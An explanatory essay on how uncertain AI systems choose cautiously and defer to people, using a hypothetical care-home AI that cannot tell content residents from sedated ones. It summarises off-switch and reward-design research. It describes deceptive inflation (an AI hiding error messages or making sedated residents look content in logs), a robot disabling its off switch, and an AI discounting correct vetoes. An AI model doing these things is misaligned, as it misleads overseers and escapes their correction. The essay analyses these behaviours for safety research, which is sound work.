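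### Choosing when no split can be trusted

Designers who don't trust any of these probabilities can use *worst-case choice*, in which the AI assumes the worst possible split for each action and takes the action that does best on that assumption. In the care home, the worst split is that every calm resident is sedated. Visits would then be worth −7.6 and medication −9.6, so the AI does nothing, which is worth −2. This avoids the harm from medication but also forgoes visits, which are really worth 5.0, so the outcome is 7 points worse than it could have been.

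Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar result. If the AI might pursue its proxy in the most damaging way possible, the person's policy with the best worst case is to switch it off immediately, which yields a gain of zero.

Some decision theorists prefer to minimise *regret*, the difference between what an action achieves and what the best action would have achieved. This doesn't help in the care home if the splits after visits and medication could each be anything. The largest possible regret is 17 points for visits, 16 for medication and 11.4 for doing nothing, so the AI again does nothing.

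Doing nothing seems safe only because the model represents its results well. If the agitated cells merged restless residents with residents in severe pain from an undiagnosed fracture, the outcomes of leaving them alone would also have an unknown split, and the worst case could be worse than that of any other action.

A less extreme approach uses a *set of probabilities*. The AI keeps every split that the evidence hasn't ruled out, without assigning a likelihood to each. Suppose the designers are confident that between 70% and 95% of residents calmed by visits are content, and that at most 60% of those calmed by medication are content.

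| Action | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Family visits | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| Medication | −9.6 | 1.8 |
| Nothing | −2.0 | −2.0 |

Visits are best whichever splits in the set are correct, so the AI can choose them without a prior. If the ranges overlapped, it might need a further rule, such as choosing the option with the best worst case.

A little evidence can greatly reduce the benefits lost to caution. Once the AI can rule out that fewer than 40% of residents are content after visits, visits are better than doing nothing even in the worst case. If the true share were 40% or less, nurses who checked ten randomly chosen residents after visits would find nine or more content less than 0.2% of the time. But the designers still have to decide how much evidence is enough to exclude a possible split. If they keep too many splits, the AI does nothing useful, and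 if they exclude the true one, they take the same risk as with an unsupported prior.

### Treating the stated goal as evidence

An AI could also be cautious only in situations that its designers didn't have in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward function that a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants:

P(true reward | written reward, training setting) ∝ P(written reward | true reward, training setting) × P(true reward)

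Designers usually check that a reward leads to good behaviour in the settings they have thought of. The written reward therefore gives a lot of information about the value of things in those settings but very little about anything else. If a robot encounters a new type of terrain, many different values for that terrain are consistent with its reward, and the robot can plan to avoid the risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues inferred the true objective from a written reward and its training setting, then had the agent plan cautiously in test settings. They report that this can reduce harmful side effects and make an agent less likely to exploit mistakes in its reward.

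The method suits the care home that had never used sedatives. Its staff asked the AI to keep residents calm at a time when every calm resident was content, so their request is almost no evidence of what they want for residents calmed by a drug. The AI can take this into account even without a state for sedation. It represents its own actions, so it can treat "calm after medication" as a new situation with an uncertain value.

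But the AI has reason to become more cautious only if something in its model looks new. If a supplier changed the recipe of the residents' bedtime drink and it began to sedate them, the AI would record the same drink and the same calm as before.

The designers also have to decide how cautious the AI should be. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compares two ways of planning with uncertain rewards. In one, the agent plans for the worst of 100 reward functions drawn at random from those it considers possible. A disastrous possibility with a 1% probability will be missed by 100 independent draws 37% of the time.

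The other way subtracts 100 times the variance of each state's reward from that state's value. The right multiplier depends on the scale of the utilities, because doubling every utility quadruples the variance. Suppose the AI thinks that calm after a family visit is equally likely to be worth 6 or 10. The average is 8 and the variance is 4, so the penalty would be 400 points, and the AI would rather leave everyone agitated. With a multiplier of 0.1, the penalty would be 0.4, and the visits would go ahead. The penalty also lowers a visit's value for the chance that it turns out better than expected.

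## Deferring to humans

An AI defers when it lets a person decide, veto its action or answer a question. Its world model then doesn't need to represent sedation separately or estimate how likely it is that someone who appears calm is sedated, because the staff apply their own concepts when the decision comes up. But if the AI chooses when to consult people, it needs a reason to do so, and merging distinct states in its world model can remove that reason.

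### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It is considering an action worth U to the human, and it moves first. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
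- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Compared with the better of the other two options, waiting therefore gains

min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

The first term is what the robot would give up on average by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would do on average by acting at once. The gain is never negative and is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

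Suppose the care-home AI thinks medication is equally likely to leave 80% or 20% of the calmed residents content. Compared with doing nothing, medication is worth either 7.6 points more or 3.8 points less, so giving it at once gains 1.9 points on average. If the staff know which split is right and can veto the medication, waiting for their decision gains 7.6 points half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 3.8.

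This works only because the human's decision depends on U. If the robot expected the human to switch it off at random, waiting would never beat the better of its other options.

A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and does worse by deferring to a less reliable one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that learns a person's utilities from their stated preferences. In this model, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those utilities.

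Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add in a footnote that a robot might need an off switch even if it knew the human's utility function exactly, because it could lack a fact that the human has and choose something the human knows to be disastrous. The care-home AI is in a worse position, because its world model doesn't even include the state that such a fact would describe.

### What an answer is worth

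The same reasoning gives a value to any question an AI might ask:

value of an answer = average best expected utility with the answer − best expected utility without it

An AI that is sure the old 80/20 split holds after every action scores medication at 5.6 and visits at 3.6. Because it thinks it already knows the split, it expects no answer to change its choice and gives the question a value of 0. The answer would actually switch its choice from medication, worth −5.8, to visits, worth 5.0, a gain of 10.8 points per resident.

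Now suppose an AI knows that visits lead to a 90/10 split but thinks medication is equally likely to lead to 80/20 or 20/80. Medication averages −0.1, so without an answer the AI chooses visits and expects 5.0. With an answer, it would choose medication half the time, for 5.6, and visits the other half, for 5.0. That averages 5.3, so asking the question is worth 0.3.

So the AI that would gain most from asking sees no reason to ask, while the one that sees some reason would choose visits anyway. The value an AI places on a question depends on how uncertain it already is, and doesn't measure how wrong it is.

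Even a little doubt can make the question valuable, though. If the first AI gave a 1% probability to the 20/80 split after medication, the question would be worth 0.01 × (3.6 + 5.8), or about 0.09 points per resident. One answer about a drug can apply to everyone who might receive it, so in a home of 50 residents it would be worth 4.7 points in total.

Designers could instead make the AI defer to humans regardless of what it believes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes doing this with a small set of fixed utilities. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), a framework by Nayebi ranks goals in strict order of priority and secures *corrigibility*, the property of accepting correction and shutdown, without relying on uncertainty about preferences. An AI could then be sure of the 80/20 split and still leave its off switch working. But the switch helps the residents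 only if somebody notices that they are sedated and presses it.

### A trigger the AI can compute

A rule for when an AI should ask a human has to use variables the AI represents. An AI with no state for sedation can't follow "ask if the resident may be sedated", but it can follow "ask before using a drug for the first time" because it represents its own actions. The second rule would catch the medication in the home that had never used sedatives, but not the change in the recipe of the bedtime drink.

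Random checks don't depend on the AI recognising anything. Suppose an unnoticed change sedates 80% of the residents it calms, in a home where nobody was sedated before. If each of 20 such residents has a 5% chance of a visit from a nurse who can reliably recognise sedation, there is a 56% chance that the nurses will find at least one sedated resident. If the chance of a visit is 10%, this rises to 81%. Random checks are a reasonable safeguard against common, reversible harms, but they would usually miss rare ones.

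### A question the human can interpret

If the AI asks whether it should make a resident calm, the staff may picture a contented resident and say yes. Their answer is honest, but it only covers the cases they have in mind. The AI should instead describe the action and the evidence: "This drug usually makes agitated residents calm within an hour. May I give it?" It can ask this without a concept of sedation, and the word "drug" gives the staff a reason to think of sedation.

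People may also misread the fact that the AI is asking at all. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives an invented example in which a warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket has partly collapsed, but the operator can't see this. The grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a fault, which gives an average of

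0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = 49

So the operator would let the grab go ahead even if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so a robot that expects this reaction doesn't ask, and the stack falls. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, she would stop the grab.

Tong shows that people can learn this over repeated rounds, either from outcomes or from the robot's requests. However, Tong's robot has information about the fault. When the care-home AI asks permission to medicate, people can't infer from the request that the resident will be sedated. At most, they can infer that the AI is doing something new.

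### Evidence from outside the AI's description

The person the AI defers to also needs evidence that the merged description leaves out. As with ratings, a nurse who sees only the AI's log can't supply that evidence.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) make this condition exact in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their version of the game, the human and the AI have separate observations, which may be incomplete. One party's observations are *redundant* if they add no information about the true state beyond what the other party has seen. If the human's observations are redundant, there is a best joint strategy in which the AI never waits for the human, and if the AI's are redundant, there is one in which it always waits. These results don't require either party to know everything.

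A merge can make the care-home AI apply this result wrongly. A nurse's visit shows whether a resident is sedated, but the AI's four states leave out that distinction. Its sensors already show which of the four states the resident is in, so it concludes that the visit adds no information and that it never needs to wait for her. Garber and colleagues assume that the structure of the game, including the list of possible states, is common knowledge, but the AI's list is incomplete.

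When each party knows something the other doesn't, even a perfectly rational human can't be sure that an AI will defer. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0. The AI knows only whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

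| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the person does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code, the average rises to 7/4, even though the person follows the same rule. Legacy code is worth running on average, and the person can now infer that the code is modern when the AI waits.

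Giving people more information can make an AI defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI does best to wait every time. If the person sees the whole number, the AI does best to run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, so the person is better off despite having less control.

Letting the AI send more messages can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one more possible message changes the AI's best behaviour from always waiting to almost never waiting. But if the AI can report everything it has seen, always waiting is again among the best strategies. This is a good reason for the care home to show nurses the AI's raw readings and planned action along with its summary, since nurses can combine these with what they see on a visit.

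The model has a single round, a rational human, free human feedback and a payoff that the human and the AI share. Garber and colleagues don't know how often cases like their examples arise in practice. They also point out that the shared payoff may leave out things the human cares about, so an AI that bypasses the human to maximise that payoff could do harm.

### Feedback from people who see only part of the situation

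AI developers often collect human judgements during training, so they need to know what these judgements reveal when people have seen only part of what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person who compares two observations by the average value of the situations that could have produced each. They prove that if each situation always produces the same observation, standard training on such comparisons favours behaviour that looks good to the person.

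When this leads to behaviour that isn't truly best, that behaviour has at least one of two faults compared with the best behaviour. In *deceptive inflation*, the AI looks better while people overestimate its results more. For example, an AI that installs software might hide its error messages. In *overjustification*, people underestimate the AI's results less, but the results are worse. The same AI might fill the log with unwanted detail to prove that it succeeded.

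If nurses rate care-home residents from the log and assume the old 80/20 split, they give every calm resident a 6, which overrates each sedated resident by 16 points. When the AI switches from family visits to medication, the share of residents who are sedated rises from 7% to 76%. The average overestimate therefore rises from 1.1 to 12.2 points, while the AI's apparent score rises from 3.6 to 5.6. This is deceptive inflation by Lang and colleagues' definition, and an AI could learn it without representing sedation.

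One possible repair is to model what the nurses believe when they read the log. But this may still leave their values undetermined. If a nurse always assumes the 80/20 split, her rating of a calm resident gives only one equation:

0.8 × U(content) + 0.2 × U(sedated) = 6

The feedback is consistent with utilities of 10 for contentment and −10 for sedation, but also with 6 and 6, or 5 and 10. The last pair ranks sedation above contentment, and no amount of feedback from this log can rule it out. Lang and colleagues call what the feedback leaves undetermined the *ambiguity*. Two sets of values are indistinguishable if their difference averages to zero under the person's beliefs about every observation.

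The ambiguity disappears if the log also records medication and the nurse believes that only 20% of medicated, calm residents are content. Her rating of −6 for these residents gives a second equation, 0.2 × U(content) + 0.8 × U(sedated) = −6, and only U(content) = 10 and U(sedated) = −10 satisfy both equations. She doesn't have to be certain about any individual resident, but the AI's designers must know what she believes, and her beliefs must differ between entries.

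*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) generalises this to people who think in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. Feedback determines the person's values if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the person would believe had occurred after some observation. If an evaluator praises a robot because its hand looks as if it is holding the ball when it is only in front of it, the praise is evidence that the evaluator values grasping.

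Lang and colleagues tested belief modelling with a simulated person in four toy settings. Standard training never produced the best behaviour, but training that used the person's true beliefs did in three of them. They attributed one of these successes to luck, since their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. They also prove that small errors about the person's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided there is no ambiguity to begin with.

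Nobody knows the beliefs of real evaluators this precisely, so Lang and Forré suggest using the features of a large pretrained model in place of the evaluator's. This works if a linear map translates the model's features into the evaluator's in a way that fits the evaluator's beliefs. They haven't tested the suggestion, and it would fail for any distinction that the model's features merge.

### The cost of asking

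In *learning to defer*, researchers train a system to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. The system is usually designed to refer a case if its own expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus a penalty for using their time. Together, the system and the person can do better than either alone if the system refers the cases in which the person is more likely to be right.

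In an invented example, 20 of 100 calm residents are sedated, but the AI labels all 100 content. Nurses who visit are right 90% of the time, and each visit takes ten minutes. In the targeted version, the AI uses an additional variable to refer 25 residents to the nurses, 15 of whom are sedated.

| Residents referred | Wrong labels | Errors saved | Nurse time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 0 |
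| 25 at random | 17.5 | 2.5 | 4 h 10 min |
| 25 targeted | 7.5 | 12.5 | 4 h 10 min |
| All 100 | 10 | 10 | 16 h 40 min |

Targeted referral takes a quarter of the time of visiting everyone and prevents more errors, because the nurses have fewer chances to mislabel contented residents. But targeting requires the AI to tell which calm residents are more likely to be sedated. If a merge removes that information, the AI can only refer them at random, and the same number of visits prevents a fifth as many errors. This is less of a problem for questions about whole actions. Checking ten residents after a new drug takes under two hours and can settle the AI's policy for everyone.

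Making the AI more uncertain so that it asks more can also make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty than that made it more likely to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### When people give wrong or inconsistent answers

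People tire, misread questions and contradict themselves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. They model a less extreme person who allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means more random decisions. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting becomes

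σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot)

Here π′, the slope of π, measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's value. Waiting is therefore attractive when the robot is very uncertain and the person responds reliably to that value. It is unattractive when the robot strongly favours one option and the person often overrules it for no good reason.

In the earlier example with a veto over medication, suppose the staff make the wrong decision with probability e, whichever split is right. Waiting then gains 3.8 − 5.7e on average, and giving the drug at once gains 1.9. Waiting is therefore better only if the staff are wrong less than a third of the time.

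The model with β generously assumes that people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. This fits somebody choosing between two similar meals, but a nurse who can't see that a resident is sedated may make a very serious mistake with complete confidence.

Asking several people helps if their mistakes are independent. If each nurse is right 90% of the time, a majority of three is right 97% of the time, though this takes three times as much of the nurses' time. Asking more nurses doesn't help if they all share a false belief about the drug.

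*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a result by Milli and colleagues that an agent can serve an imperfectly rational person better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following orders. This is a fair objection to blind obedience, but it assumes the agent has a good model of those preferences. Suppose the AI that is sure of the 80/20 split hears a nurse veto medication. It calculates that the drug is clearly the best choice. Her veto is correct, but the AI has no state that would let it understand why, so it may conclude that she is irrational and give her next veto less weight.

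A veto therefore protects people best against a merge if it doesn't depend on the AI's opinion of their judgement. But the AI must then obey mistaken vetoes too. That seems acceptable when stopping does little harm and can be reversed, as with a sedative that nobody urgently needs, but not when a resident needs immediate treatment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that a robot with another source of information may choose to disable the switch, get the information there and then decide for itself.

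### Choices that more information won't settle

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, proposes that designers should build machines to leave hard choices to people. *The Parity Model*, a project page from Oxford's Faculty of Law, presents this as a change in how AI systems handle decisions that involve values.

A choice can be hard in Chang's sense even if the person has all the facts. *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, gives the example of choosing between becoming a commercial lawyer and becoming a philosopher. Chang calls these options *on a par* because neither is better and they aren't equally good either. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in one would settle the choice, but it usually doesn't.

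A care home resident in pain could take a stronger drug that leaves her comfortable but drowsy, or a weaker one that leaves her sore but alert enough to enjoy visitors. She may understand both options perfectly and still find neither better, without finding them equally good. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or ranked.

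On Chang's view, a person can settle a hard choice by committing to one option, and the commitment itself gives them a reason to prefer it. If so, predicting what the resident would choose is no substitute for letting her choose. This differs from the off-switch game, where the human already has an answer and the AI defers in order to learn it. Different answers from two residents, or from one resident in different years, also needn't be errors that an AI should average away.

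The proposal depends on the machine recognising which choices are hard. Benavoli and colleagues describe agents with several utility functions, for instance one for comfort and one for alertness. Such an agent can reject any option that another option beats on every function, and leave the choice among the rest open. But this also leaves open choices that few people would find hard, such as whether to give up a lot of alertness for a tiny gain in comfort.

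Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents built on this kind of optimisation are structurally unable to identify options that can't be measured on a common scale, and that keeping a human in the loop is not enough in many settings. A merge makes the problem worse, because an AI with a variable for comfort but none for alertness will rate the stronger drug as better and find no hard choice to hand over to a human.
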